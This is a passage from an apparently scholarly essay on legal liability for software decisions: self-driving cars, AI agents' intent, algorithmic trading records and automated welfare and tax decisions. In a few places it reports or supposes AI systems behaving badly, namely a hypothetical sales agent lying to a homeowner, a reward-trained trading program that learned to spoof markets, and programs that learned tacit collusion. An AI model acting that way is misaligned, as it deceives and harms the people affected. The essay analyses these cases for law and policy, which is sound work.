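| Modified comparative fault: the same, but a claimant who is 50% or more at fault gets nothing | $700,000 | $0 |
| Contributory negligence: a claimant with any fault gets nothing | $0 | $0 |

An injured passenger in the speeding car, who did nothing wrong, could recover the full $1 million. In a state where each wrongdoer pays only its own share, the manufacturer would pay $700,000 and the speeding driver would pay $300,000.

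The legal fiction that the software is a driver makes the jury's job easier here. Jurors can compare two ways of driving, as they routinely do, instead of weighing a speeding offence against the design of a prediction model.

### Handing over control

Fault is harder to divide when a human and a computer share control of a car. Widen and Koopman (2023), in *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, distinguish four modes of operation: testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional. They want a statute to specify when responsibility passes from one driver to the other, because they fear manufacturers could otherwise use the complexity of the interaction to avoid liability.

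Koopman summarised the handover rules in AutoVision News' *The Moral Crumple Zone*. The computer driver has the duty of care while it is steering. The duty returns to the human if the computer driver asks them to take over, or if they ignore warnings from the system that monitors drivers' attention, but in both cases they first have ten seconds to regain control. Widen and Koopman (2024), in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle*, would make this protection absolute, so that no jury could find the human at fault during the set period.

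If the teacher's car signaled for help and crashed six seconds later, the teacher could not be at fault, even if they were still putting down a book. Fourteen seconds after the signal, the teacher would have the duty of care.

The ten-second figure matches the grace period in a UN standard for automated lane-keeping. A fixed period has the advantage that lawyers can check it against the car's records. But some drivers will need longer, and a crash may already be unavoidable when the car signals the driver to take over. Widen and Koopman raise this last problem themselves in Jurist's *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law*. A sensible statute would let a jury blame the computer driver for creating the danger even after the ten seconds had run out.

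In supervisory mode, the human is supposed to watch the road while the computer steers. Under the proposal, the car must monitor the driver's attention effectively, and the driver must intervene when a reasonable person would know to do so. People are bad at watching a machine that almost never goes wrong, so a rule that only required them to pay attention would leave them liable for much of the harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this danger a "moral crumple zone", in which a human operator takes the blame for a complex system's failure.

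### Is the fiction worth having?

Reason Foundation's *Missouri should not create special liability rules for autonomous vehicles* argues that ordinary tort law is probably adequate. The think tank opposed two bills that would have assigned liability for both product defects and negligent operation.

Companies' behavior gives this view some support. Widen says in Center for Auto Safety's *Part 1 with Philip Koopman and William H. Widen* that the robotaxi firm Cruise accepted that its vehicles owed other road users a duty of care. On that basis, Cruise would have been liable for worsening a woman's injuries when one of its cars dragged her along a San Francisco street in 2023. This required no new statute, but another company may not accept that its vehicles owe such a duty.

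Robert Rabin, a tort scholar interviewed in Stanford Law School's *Fully Autonomous Vehicles Hit the Streets*, expects that as automation spreads, there will be far fewer accident claims and a much higher proportion of them will concern product defects. Technical arguments about risks and benefits would then replace ordinary questions about whether someone took care. If Rabin is right, existing law will still work for people with large claims, but people with small ones, such as a pedestrian with a broken wrist, will be worse off than they are today.

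Another worry is that a human standard fits machines badly. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* describes Waymo's own benchmark, a hypothetical driver who is never impaired and always watches the road. Koopman prefers a "careful and competent" driver who also adjusts to the situation. The difference matters for a Santa Monica crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school. A computer may brake faster than any human, but Koopman would also consider whether the car was driving cautiously enough for a chaotic school drop-off.

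The human standard may therefore be more demanding than it sounds, though it still doesn't cover everything machines do. A robotaxi that often brakes for no visible reason might be hit from behind twice as often as a human-driven car, with the following driver at fault every time. Koopman and Widen accept that safety statistics must count such crashes whoever is to blame. If computers eventually avoid accidents that no human could, a claimant whose car only matched a careful human driver would need product liability to argue that a better design was available.

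Manufacturers might object that the rule penalises them even when their cars are safer than human drivers. Suppose human drivers in a city negligently cause 100 crashes a year at $1 million each, and computer drivers would cause 50. The manufacturer would owe $50 million, where drivers and their insurers used to owe $100 million. It would have to pass this cost on to its customers, who would need less insurance of their own.

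The last objection is that a legislature can make the manufacturer pay without pretending that software is a driver. A 2025 bill in the Texas Legislature, House Bill 5117, proposed to treat the manufacturer of an engaged automated driving system as the vehicle's operator, but only for determining liability in a collision. This identifies who pays but leaves the standard of care unclear. A manufacturer whose car ran a red light could argue that it was still a careful operator because its engineers had tested everything properly. The computer driver rule prevents this argument by requiring the jury to judge the driving rather than the engineering.

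A legislature could achieve the same result without the fiction by making the manufacturer liable for driving that would be negligent if a human had done it. The fiction is therefore shorthand for that rule, and the proposal passes Kelsen's test. Widen and Koopman also value the fiction because American states regulate drivers while the federal government regulates equipment, so calling the software a driver keeps these cases with the states.

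The UK goes further and does not require fault at this stage. *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, under which the insurer must compensate people injured by an automated vehicle while it is driving itself. The insurer can limit its liability if someone altered the vehicle without authorisation or failed to install a required update. This is simpler for the pedestrian, who does not have to prove that anybody, human or hypothetical, drove carelessly. But the manufacturer has less reason to improve the software unless the insurer can pass the cost on to the manufacturer.

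### Risky agents without intentions

Most people have a better idea of how a careful driver behaves than of how a careful chatbot does. Many of the rules that might apply to a chatbot also depend on what the speaker intended. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, worry that a firm could escape these rules by having a program do what an employee could not lawfully do.

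Ayres and Balkin observe that the law already deals with missing or hard-to-prove intentions in two ways. It can ascribe an intention, as when it treats people who know that harm is practically certain as if they wanted it. It can also apply an objective standard and ask what a reasonable person would have done. They would use both for AI. The law would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and the people who design, maintain and deploy it would have to take reasonable care, or greater care where the law already requires it.

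The program is never responsible. Ayres and Balkin compare it to an agent working for a principal, and argue that people should not be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI agent.

Ayres and Balkin's main example is defamation. An American public figure who sues over a false statement must prove "actual malice", meaning the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to list a senator's crimes and it invents three. The chatbot has no malice, so they would treat it like a badly designed product and ask whether its designers had taken reasonable steps, such as testing it and filtering its output. A user who wrote the prompt to get damaging material, whether or not it was true, and then published it would have acted with actual malice.

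Ayres and Balkin defend the lower standard for designers by arguing that the higher one exists because human speakers might otherwise be too afraid of honest mistakes to say things that are true. A program, they argue, has no such fear. That is right, but the company that runs the program might well block every criminal allegation against a politician, including the true ones. They reply that the law does not excuse a malicious speaker just because listeners want to hear the speech. But a malicious speaker already meets the higher standard for liability, so the reply does not explain why listeners should lose true information because a designer was merely careless.

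Objective standards also depend on what a reasonable person could have foreseen. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on negligence and AI agents, argues that developers put responsibility in the wrong place when they call a harm unforeseeable because it came about in a novel or obscure way. That seems correct for AI agents, which developers sell partly for their ability to find their own ways to complete a task. A developer can predict that some of those ways will be harmful, even though it may be unable to predict the particular one.

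In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) are more willing than Ayres and Balkin to talk about an AI system's intentions, though they also do not want to make the system a legal person. They cite experiments in which AI agents persisted in goals and developed strategies, and they propose factors for deciding when the law should treat such conduct as intentional for a particular purpose.

### Duties for something that cannot be punished

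O'Keefe and colleagues would impose legal duties directly on AI agents by treating them as "legal actors", entities that the law regards as capable of their own actions and bound by duties. A legal actor need not have any rights. The law already separates rights from duties for young children, who have many rights and few duties, and an AI agent would be the reverse. They argue that if a knife could tell that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require the knife to retract it.

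Suppose a roofing company's AI sales agent tells a homeowner that her sound roof is about to collapse, and she pays $9,000 for repairs. For a human salesperson to be guilty of a deceptive business practice under the Model Penal Code, the person must have known that the statement was false or been reckless about it. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several ways to apply such a requirement to an agent:

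- A court could treat the agent as knowing whatever information it had received, such as an inspection report that found nothing wrong.
- Its instructions and training could be evidence of what it was trying to do.
- Its written reasoning might refer to the lie, although such reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer.
- The law could drop the mental element for AI agents and ask only whether a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm.

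These are workable ways to decide whether the agent broke the law, but the agent cannot pay a fine. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want developers and principals to have their own duty to ensure that their agents are designed to obey the law. If the roofing company told the agent to frighten customers, the company broke that duty, and a developer who never tested whether the agent would refuse may have broken it too. The case is harder if both took every reasonable precaution and the agent lied anyway. The agent has then broken the law and there may be nobody to sanction, though the homeowner could still ask the company for her money back.

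Rhode Island's House Bill 5224 of 2025, which O'Keefe and colleagues cite, would fill this gap for some models. It would make developers strictly liable for certain harms to third parties if the model's conduct would count as negligence, an intentional tort or a crime had an adult human of sound mind done the same. This resembles the computer driver rule but applies well beyond driving.

In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), the economist Shruti Rajagopalan argues that for two thousand years, nonhuman legal persons such as corporations and Hindu idols have operated through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. AI agents act without legal status, and sometimes without any identifiable human in that role. She is arguing against proposals for AI personhood, but her objection about enforcement applies equally to a legal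 actor without rights.

O'Keefe and colleagues have good reason to focus on design, because suing people afterwards sometimes fails. Government officials and the state are often immune from such claims, so a government AI agent that refuses an unlawful order may be more useful than a right to compensation. This makes their proposal more convincing as a safety requirement than as a way to assign blame.

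### Why homicide is different

A company or an insurer can pay damages for driving that no human did, and nobody has to pretend that the payer had a guilty mind. Homicide law does not allow this substitution. Mixon explains that in California, every form of homicide above criminal negligence requires a subjective mental state in a particular defendant. A prosecutor cannot attribute an intention to the car based on its behaviour and use that to convict an engineer of murder.

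Ayres and Balkin relax the requirement of a guilty mind for programs because a program has no liberty to lose. An engineer can be imprisoned, so the same reasoning shows why legislatures should be reluctant to relax the requirement for engineers.

Prosecutors have so far charged the humans in the car. In Jurist, Widen and Koopman discuss an Uber safety driver in Arizona and a Tesla owner in California, both charged with homicide after automation had been controlling the speed, steering and brakes. The Uber driver pleaded guilty to a felony and the Tesla owner pleaded no contest. Neither went to jail. Prosecutors treated each as ultimately responsible for the car, which Widen and Koopman think ignored how easily people become complacent when automation usually works.

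In June 2026 a Tesla left the road in Harris County, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The car was operating with its automated driving assistance system, according to court papers cited in Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026). WRGA's *Driver charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, kills grandmother* (2026) reports that the driver said Full Self-Driving, Tesla's supervised system, was engaged.

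According to the arrest affidavit, the car was travelling at 73 miles an hour through a residential neighbourhood while the driver overrode the system with the accelerator. Investigators also found searches on his phone from the month before about whether Full Self-Driving was aggressive enough.

Manslaughter in Texas requires recklessness, so the state must prove that the driver was aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and consciously disregarded it. If the accelerator evidence holds up, it is much stronger than the searches, because it shows that he pressed the pedal himself seconds before the crash. The searches suggest what he wanted from the software, but not what he was aware of on that street. Mixon adds that Tesla offers aggressive driving as a menu option, a speed profile called "Mad Max", and wonders whose state of mind such a setting represents.

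The case was still pending on August 7, 2026. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration is also investigating the crash (Chen, *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter for Texas crash that killed a woman*, 2026), and the victim's family has filed a lawsuit (ABC7 Chicago, *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman*, 2026). A civil jury can divide fault between a driver and a manufacturer by percentages, but the criminal jury cannot divide guilt this way and has to decide whether the driver was reckless.

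In Harris County, prosecutors at least had a person to charge. If an empty robotaxi killed a pedestrian, they would have to consider charging the company. Courts can attribute employees' knowledge to a corporation, but only if some employee knew of the risk. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay* reports that the Austin school district documented Waymo cars passing stopped school buses at least 25 times in the 2025–26 school year. Waymo corrected its software in December 2025, but more violations followed. If one of those later violations had killed a child, a prosecutor could have shown that Waymo knew of the danger, but Waymo could have cited the correction as evidence that it had not disregarded that danger.

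A fatal mistake of a kind nobody had seen before would be even harder to prosecute, and it might be that no one committed a crime. The victim's family could still sue. Some countries have written special rules for such cases, and *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes* (Giannini and Kwik, 2023) compares those of Singapore, France and the UK. One option is to punish people for things they did themselves, as the UK does when a firm hides safety information from regulators. A prosecutor can then prove that an executive knew about a missing report without having to establish whether the car detected the pedestrian.

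## Trading algorithms named as decision-makers in market records

Since 2018, investment firms in Europe that report a trade to securities regulators have had to identify the person or algorithm that decided to make it. If the trade turns out to be manipulative and the report identifies only software, the regulator still needs a person or firm to penalise.

### How an algorithm's order reaches the exchange

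Suppose a trading firm in Dublin uses its own money to buy shares that have fallen behind those of similar companies. It employs a trader, Nora Byrne, but leaves most of the work to software. A typical purchase goes like this:

1. An investment decision algorithm chooses which share to buy.
2. An execution algorithm works out how to buy it, splitting the order into smaller ones and choosing the exchange, the moment and the price.
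3. The firm's automatic checks block any order that is too large or too far from the market price.
4. The exchange matches the order with a seller's.
5. The firm reports the trade to its national regulator by the end of the next working day.

The distinction between the two kinds of algorithm comes from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which sets out the controls firms need for trading software. Byrne can also choose the share herself and leave the buying to the program. According to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*, that still counts as algorithmic trading if the program determines anything about the order beyond where to send it.

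Regulators want to know what made each decision because manipulation usually shows up as a pattern across many orders. A firm may run dozens of programs, and one program's suspicious orders can be hidden among the others' ordinary ones. The preamble to the European Commission's reporting rules, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017), gives a bolder reason, which is that persons or computer algorithms that make investment decisions "may be responsible for market abuse".

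Market reporting rules require a firm to enter a code in a field when software made the trading decision, but nobody's liability depends on the entry. Naming the algorithm as the decision-maker cannot be correct as a statement of law, because the EU's Market Abuse Regulation prohibits "a person" from manipulating a market.

### A sample record

Article 8 of the reporting regulation covers the investment decision, and article 9 covers execution. The UK kept both when it left the EU. The text of article 8 appears in *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*, from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the UK's markets. The firm creates its own identifier for the algorithm. The identifier must be unique to each set of code or trading strategy, and the firm must use it consistently in every market and never reuse it for something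 else.

The relevant lines of the Dublin firm's report might look like this, with invented codes for two of its programs:

| Field | Software chooses and buys | Byrne chooses and buys |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Firm executing the trade | The firm's 20-character identifier | The same |
| 57. Investment decision | LAGGARD07 | IE19880503NORA#BYRNE |
| 59. Execution | SLICER12 | IE19880503NORA#BYRNE |
| 60. Country of the branch supervising the person responsible for execution | Blank | IE |

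Byrne's identifier combines her nationality, her date of birth and the first five letters of each name, so a regulator can identify her from the report alone, but no one outside the firm can tell what LAGGARD07 refers to. Orders sent to the exchange carry similar labels. *MiFID II / MiFIR Flagging Requirements*, a guide from the software vendor KodiHQ, lists 22 as the code for an execution decision made by an algorithm and 24 as the code for one made by a person.

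Field 60 of a transaction report must be blank when an algorithm executes the trade, according to *Transaction reporting, order record keeping and clock synchronisation under MiFID II* (2016) from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator. This makes some sense, because the field is about a person. But someone also supervises the algorithm SLICER12, and the report doesn't show where that supervisor works.

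Byrne and the software may also share the work. If she sets limits on price and timing each morning and the program does the rest, the firm decides which of them was primarily responsible for execution, using criteria it wrote in advance. Two firms that work the same way could therefore report different answers.

### The revisions of 2025 and 2026

The EU has not changed these fields so far. ESMA consulted on changes to the reporting standards but proposed none in its *Final Report on RTS 22 on transaction data reporting and RTS 24* (2025), because it wanted to review several overlapping reporting systems together. ESMA's *Final Report on the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026) recommends replacing those systems with a single one in which firms report each trade once. It also lists some optional fields that national regulators should stop pursuing in the meantime, such as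 the one for short selling. The fields that identify a person or an algorithm are not on the list.

The FCA's *Improving the UK transaction reporting regime* (2026) cuts the transaction report from 65 fields to 52 from April 3, 2028. The new form still names the person or algorithm, in fields 51 and 52. The detailed rules, in the FCA's *Markets in Financial Instruments* (2026), add guidance on whom a firm should name when several people were involved. That person should have had some practical involvement in the decision, so it may not be appropriate to name a senior manager who had little. This makes the record more accurate about who did the trading, but it also means the record is not a list of who answers for it.

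When a person and an algorithm share an investment decision, one rule requires the firm to determine "the person" with primary responsibility. The instructions for exchanges' own records of orders refer to that rule but allow either the person or the algorithm to be named. The difference may be only a drafting error.

When a firm outside the UK reporting regime, such as a New York trading firm with no British office, sends an order to a London exchange, the exchange must record the algorithm responsible for the decision, if there was one. If a human decided, the exchange must leave the field blank, so the record can name software as the decision-maker but never a person. The FCA had practical reasons for a similar change to the trade reports that exchanges submit for these firms. JD Supra's *Improving UK Transaction Reporting* explains that the duty to supply human decision-makers' details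 had discouraged firms from joining UK markets and caused frequent errors.

### Registering the operator instead

CME Group, which runs the largest American futures exchanges, attributes automated orders to people. Its Rule 576 requires a unique identifier for everyone who enters orders on its electronic platform. If a program generates the orders, the identifier belongs to the person who operates the program, or to a registered team if several people share the work. A separate marker on each order shows whether it was manual or automated.

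If the Dublin firm traded futures in Chicago, the exchange could trace an odd order at 3 a.m. to Byrne or her team, and the marker would show that software had sent it. The exchange could call her while the program was still running. The European report arrives the next day and identifies the algorithm, LAGGARD07.

But the operator may be a junior employee who switches a program on and off and has never seen its code. Such a person is easy to find and blame for a colleague's design, which is the danger Elish described with her "moral crumple zone". An operator's identifier also doesn't show which of several programs placed the order. The two designs would work better together than alone.

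India has come closer to combining them for retail customers. In February 2025 its markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), required every algorithmic order from these customers to carry an identifier issued by the exchange. The full rules took effect in April 2026, after several extensions. Customers who write their own programs must register them through their broker if they send more than ten orders a second, a threshold set by the exchanges.

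SEBI also settled who answers to the customer. The broker is the principal, and any firm that supplies algorithms through the broker's systems is its agent in the ordinary legal sense. If a customer complains about a program bought from a small software company, the broker must handle the complaint. The identifier therefore leads through the exchange's register to a firm that cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the algorithm's supplier.

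### Penalties that need no intent

A regulator often does not need to know who decided on a trade, because the firm has broken the law by failing to control its software. In the most expensive example, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on August 1, 2012.

Knight had written new code for its order router, the program that sent customers' orders to exchanges. The code reused a flag that had once activated Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never deleted. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one, and no second person checked. When the market opened, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg. It kept sending orders to the market because the part that counted completed purchases no longer worked.

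While handling 212 customer orders, the router produced more than four million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error, but nobody treated them as alerts. During the crisis, staff made matters worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly.

In October 2013 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market access rule, which requires brokers to have controls that keep erroneous orders off the market. The SEC did not have to show that anyone at Knight had intended the trades or known about them in time to stop them. It charged no individual, but it objected that the chief executive's annual certification of the controls left out what the rule required. The fine was less than 3% of what Knight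 had already lost, so it probably added little to the firm's reasons to be careful. A fine would matter much more to a firm whose software loses other people's money instead of its own.

By asking Knight, the SEC could learn anything that an identifier for the router would have shown. Identifying each version of the code might have helped Knight's own engineers, though, because every bad order would have carried the old version's label.

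European firms have similar duties. The chapter *General organisational requirements*, from the UK's copy of the EU rules on trading software, requires compliance staff to have a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work. They must always be able to contact the people responsible for each algorithm and whoever can use the "kill functionality", which cancels the firm's orders. So the Dublin firm must already know who is responsible for LAGGARD07, even though its report leaves that person out. Linklaters' *ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* notes that firms using AI should also be able to explain how it affects their algorithms' decisions.

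In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked part of it, but the rest went to an execution algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. Several Nordic markets briefly crashed. The algorithm had carried out the order as instructed. In 2024, UK regulators fined Citigroup's London business £61.6 million for weak controls, which had let the trader dismiss hundreds of warnings at once.

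In the UK, named people can be held responsible alongside the firm. A senior manager must take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in the area they run, and the FCA can fine or ban one who does not. The firm must also certify each year that the staff who approve trading algorithms are fit for the job. According to Mondaq, this requirement came from an FCA consultation on new certification functions. A regulator that wants to hold an individual responsible can therefore start with the firm's chart of responsibilities, without looking at the trade report.

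### What Coscia asked for

Poor controls are not enough for a conviction when the offence requires intent. In 2011 Michael Coscia, an American futures trader, hired a programmer to build two trading programs. Each placed a small order that Coscia wanted filled and much larger orders on the other side of the market that he did not want filled. When he wanted to buy, the large sell orders made it look as if the price was about to fall. Other traders lowered their prices, his small order was filled at the lower price, and the program cancelled the large ones. It then did the same in reverse to sell at a profit. The cycle took about two-thirds of a second, and Coscia made $1.4 million in under three months.

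Congress banned spoofing in 2010, defining it as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Coscia, accused of spoofing, argued that fast traders legitimately cancel most of their orders. They do, so prosecutors could not rely on cancellations alone.

The programmer testified that Coscia wanted the large orders as decoys. The programs were built to cancel them after a fraction of a second, or as soon as anyone began to accept them. On CME's markets, about 36% of Coscia's small orders went through, compared with 0.08% of the large ones. In *United States v. Coscia* (2017), a federal appeals court found the evidence of intent sufficient and upheld his conviction and three-year sentence.

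Coscia had specified what the software should do, so the court could consider his intent rather than the software's. The court in *Quoine v B2C2* similarly looked to a person's state of mind, but that person was the programmer, not the customer. A programmer may not share the customer's purpose. Jitesh Thakkar built a program for another trader, Navinder Sarao, who pleaded guilty to spoofing. In 2019 a judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy, the jury could not agree on the remaining charges, and prosecutors dropped the case.

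An algorithm identifier could have helped investigators separate the orders from Coscia's two programs from the rest of the market's and spot the gap between fill rates of 36% and 0.08%, but it would not have shown what he said to his programmer.

### Manipulation that nobody asked for

A firm that trains a learning algorithm gives it a goal, usually profit, and lets it develop its own strategy. In 2022 the computer scientist David Byrd put a hand-written spoofing program into a simulated stock market and used its orders to train a detector. Byrd then replaced the spoofing program with a learning program rewarded only for profit, which learned to spoof on its own as the best strategy. When Byrd used the detector to reduce the reward for spoofing, the program stopped spoofing and still made money, though less than before.

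Learning programs can also coordinate without an agreement. In simulations published in 2025, the economists Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found that programs trading on private information learned to compete less with one another, which raised their profits. The programs did this without communicating or being told to collude. The Bank of England warned in April 2025 that trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely, without their managers intending or knowing it.

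Simulated markets are simpler than real ones, where other traders adapt and exchanges watch for spoofing. No regulator appears to have publicly shown yet that a firm's learning algorithm arrived at manipulation by itself. In the most prominent recent case against an algorithmic trading firm, India's market regulator, SEBI, alleged a deliberate scheme. In July 2025 it provisionally seized about $570 million from the American firm Jane Street, accusing it of manipulating an Indian share index. SEBI relied partly on trades that the firm made after an exchange had warned it in February. Jane Street denies manipulation.

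If the Dublin firm's program taught itself to spoof, the EU's Market Abuse Regulation would be fairly easy to apply. It covers orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and a regulator can fine the firm for them without proving that anyone meant to mislead. Criminal penalties for serious manipulation, however, generally require intent.

American prosecutors would have a harder time, because the spoofing ban requires an intention to cancel and nobody at the firm asked for decoys. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which enforces the ban in civil cases, has said that recklessness is not enough. The firm might still be liable for poor supervision, and its position would change once somebody understood what the program was doing. An employee who sees the pattern in an alert and leaves the program running for the profits has made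 much the same choice as Coscia. As with deals made by a bargaining agent, though, a rule that depends on knowledge favors firms that never check what their software is doing.

The law professor Yesha Yadav argued in 2016 that none of the usual liability standards fits algorithmic markets well. Intent is too hard to prove, reasonable care is hard to define for programs that can go wrong even when everyone was careful, and liability without fault could drive useful traders away. The last worry is weaker for spoofing than for accidents like Knight's. A firm can test for spoofing before deploying a program and monitor for it afterwards, as Byrd's detector suggests, and a firm that prevents its program from spoofing loses only profits it should not have had. It seems sensible to fine the firm for the effect and reserve prison for people who intended it.

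### From a code to a person

The European identifier is good at connecting trades to one another. Because the Dublin firm must use LAGGARD07 in every market, a regulator can collect all of the program's trades and look for a pattern. Finding the responsible human takes a second step, in which the regulator asks the firm. For that request to produce a useful answer, the firm would have to be able to link the code to several other things:

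- the version of the program that was running at the time;
- the person who set its goal and limits, and the person who approved it for use;
- whoever was monitoring it that day and could have stopped it;
- the test results and alerts, with the names of the people who saw them.

Firms should already have much of this, because EU rules require them to record who made and who approved each material change to their trading software. Better Regulation's *Record keeping of transactions and order processing* shows that a firm's own order records have separate entries for the responsible trader and the responsible algorithm, while the trade report has room for only one.

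*FCA multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (Regulation Tomorrow, 2025) describes the FCA's examination of controls at ten firms that trade on their own account. According to Charles Russell Speechlys, the best firms kept inventories that went well beyond a list of their algorithms. At weaker firms, compliance staff had too little technical understanding to challenge the traders. If a regulator asked such a firm about LAGGARD07, the firm might name someone who could not explain the program.

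Regulators could instead require a human's identifier next to the algorithm's in every report. That would spread personal data through millions of records, and the FCA's experience suggests that many entries would be wrong. It would be cheaper to require each firm to record one accountable person for every code, with dates, and produce the entry within a day of a request. The same choice arises in proposals to give AI agents identifiers.

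Even good records are hard to maintain for algorithms that learn. A program that retrains itself overnight may follow a different strategy in the morning although no employee has changed its code, and the reporting rules do not specify whether it then needs a new identifier. India's rules for retail algorithms offer a possible model. If customers cannot see an algorithm's logic, its provider must register it again whenever the logic changes. Applying this rule to retraining would slow firms down, but someone would have to take responsibility for each new version before it traded.

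## Computer decisions treated as decisions of public officials

A European trade report can name an algorithm where a regulator might want a person, whereas social security law often attributes a program's decision to an official. For example, when a program calculates that someone must repay A$3,000 in benefits and no official looks at the figure, the statute treats the result as a decision by the head of the department, even though everyone knows the head did not make it.

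Legislatures use this fiction because statutes usually give powers to an office-holder, such as a minister or a commissioner. If a computer exercises the power, a claimant can argue that nobody with authority decided the claim, and the agency can argue that there is no decision to appeal.

### What the clauses require of the official

In Australia, section 6A of the *Social Security (Administration) Act 1999* allows the Secretary, the department's most senior public servant, to arrange for computer programs to make decisions. The programs must be under the Secretary's control, and what a program decides is "taken to be a decision made by the Secretary". This is a deeming clause, so the decision counts as the Secretary's even if the Secretary was unaware of it.

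The British version is more explicit that the computer itself decides. Under section 2 of the UK's *Social Security Act 1998*, an officer may make a decision that belongs to the Secretary of State, the responsible minister, and so may "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". If a contractor may make the decision for the minister, so may a computer for whose operation the contractor is responsible.

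Neither clause requires an official to review a decision or even to know that it exists. The Australian Secretary must control the programs and the British officer must be responsible for running the computer, but both can do this without seeing any of the results. Counsel's *Good decision making AI ADM in welfare benefits* suggests that the British section presumes real human responsibility, so a department that left its computers without oversight might be acting unlawfully.

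Some clauses, such as section 101B of Australia's *National Health Act 1953*, as published by AustLII, treat a program's action as the official's own but also let the official substitute a different decision. Without such a power, an official may have to answer for a result they cannot change.

Section 6A mostly passes Kelsen's test. Without the fiction, the rule is that the department must defend a program's decision on appeal and correct it if it is wrong. This restatement is less helpful when the law requires an official to make a judgment, such as whether it would be fair to waive a debt, because the department can answer for the result even though nobody made that judgment.

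### The tax letter that was not a decision

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a Federal Court of Australia case, the taxpayer Joseph Pintarich relied on a computer-generated letter that no official had read. He had filed several years of tax returns late. In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office told him that he owed A$1,156,787.72, including about A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel all the interest, and the request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart.

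The two men spoke by phone in early December. Celantano wrote in his note that he wanted the tax itself, A$821,762.75, paid while the office considered the interest. Pintarich remembered Celantano saying that if he paid by February "it will all be over and done with". Pintarich asked for this in writing to take to his bank.

Celantano typed some details into a system that produced letters from templates. The letter of December 8 contained an agreement to accept A$839,115.43 by January 30, and described this "payout figure" as including interest. Celantano did not read the letter before it went out and could not later explain how the sentence about interest got there. Pintarich's bank relied on the letter when it lent him the money, and he paid on time.

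In May 2015 the tax office refused to cancel most of the interest and demanded another A$344,604.90. A year later, after further requests, it cancelled a small part. Pintarich asked the court to set this last decision aside, arguing that the letter had already cancelled the rest of the interest and that the office could not decide the same question twice.

All three appeal judges thought that the letter, on its natural reading, accepted the lump sum in full settlement. Pintarich still lost, by two to one. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) sets out the majority's view that a decision has two elements:

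1. Somebody reaches a conclusion through a mental process.
2. An outward act expresses that conclusion.

The letter was an outward act, but Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest. He wrongly believed he lacked the authority to cancel so much. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair, but thought such a situation was "unlikely to arise very often".

Justice Kerr, dissenting, thought that the majority's description of a decision was becoming "an artefact of the past", since agencies already used automated systems to decide claims in bulk. He would have asked whether the letter arose from the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. If Celantano had dictated a letter, received it back with a mistake and signed it without checking, the office could not have disowned it, and Kerr saw no reason to treat the template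 letter differently. The reasoning would not extend to a tax demand from a dog catcher, who has no authority over tax.

Kerr has the better argument. The only direct evidence of what an officer was thinking comes from the officer, who works for the agency that does not want to be bound by the letter. The prediction that such cases would be rare also looks optimistic. According to Accountants Daily's *Fulsome survey of facts and evidence required ATO speaks on correspondence error*, the tax office used this template 82,217 times in a year, and the officer could not view or change the letter. Most of those letters were presumably correct, but officers had no chance to catch any that were wrong.

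Private firms would find it harder to make the tax office's argument. The German court in the airline case read an automated message as a human recipient would understand it, and American commissioners infer a firm's intention from how it programs and uses its software. On appeal, Pintarich tried to argue that the letter was a binding contract, or at least a promise the office could not take back. The judges refused to hear these arguments because he had not raised them at trial, when the office could have answered them with evidence.

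The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018, Campbell (2018) reports in *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*. Pintarich therefore still owed most of the interest and had to pay the tax office's legal costs. The office later accepted that taxpayers should be able to rely on what it tells them, according to Sladen Legal's *ATO Decision Impact Statement on Pintarich*. It also noted that it had three times considered cancelling the interest and had never thought full cancellation justified.

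No clause like section 6A applied to the power to cancel interest. Such a clause removes the need for a mental process when a program decides a claim by itself. Pintarich might still have lost with one in place, because nobody had set up the letter system to decide anything about interest. A legislature that wants to protect people in his position should also make agencies responsible for the content of the automated letters they send.

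### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Australia's Robodebt scheme involved far more people. It tried to identify overpaid welfare recipients by comparing the income they had reported to the benefits agency with the tax office's records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax figures often covered a whole year, so the scheme averaged them to estimate fortnightly income.

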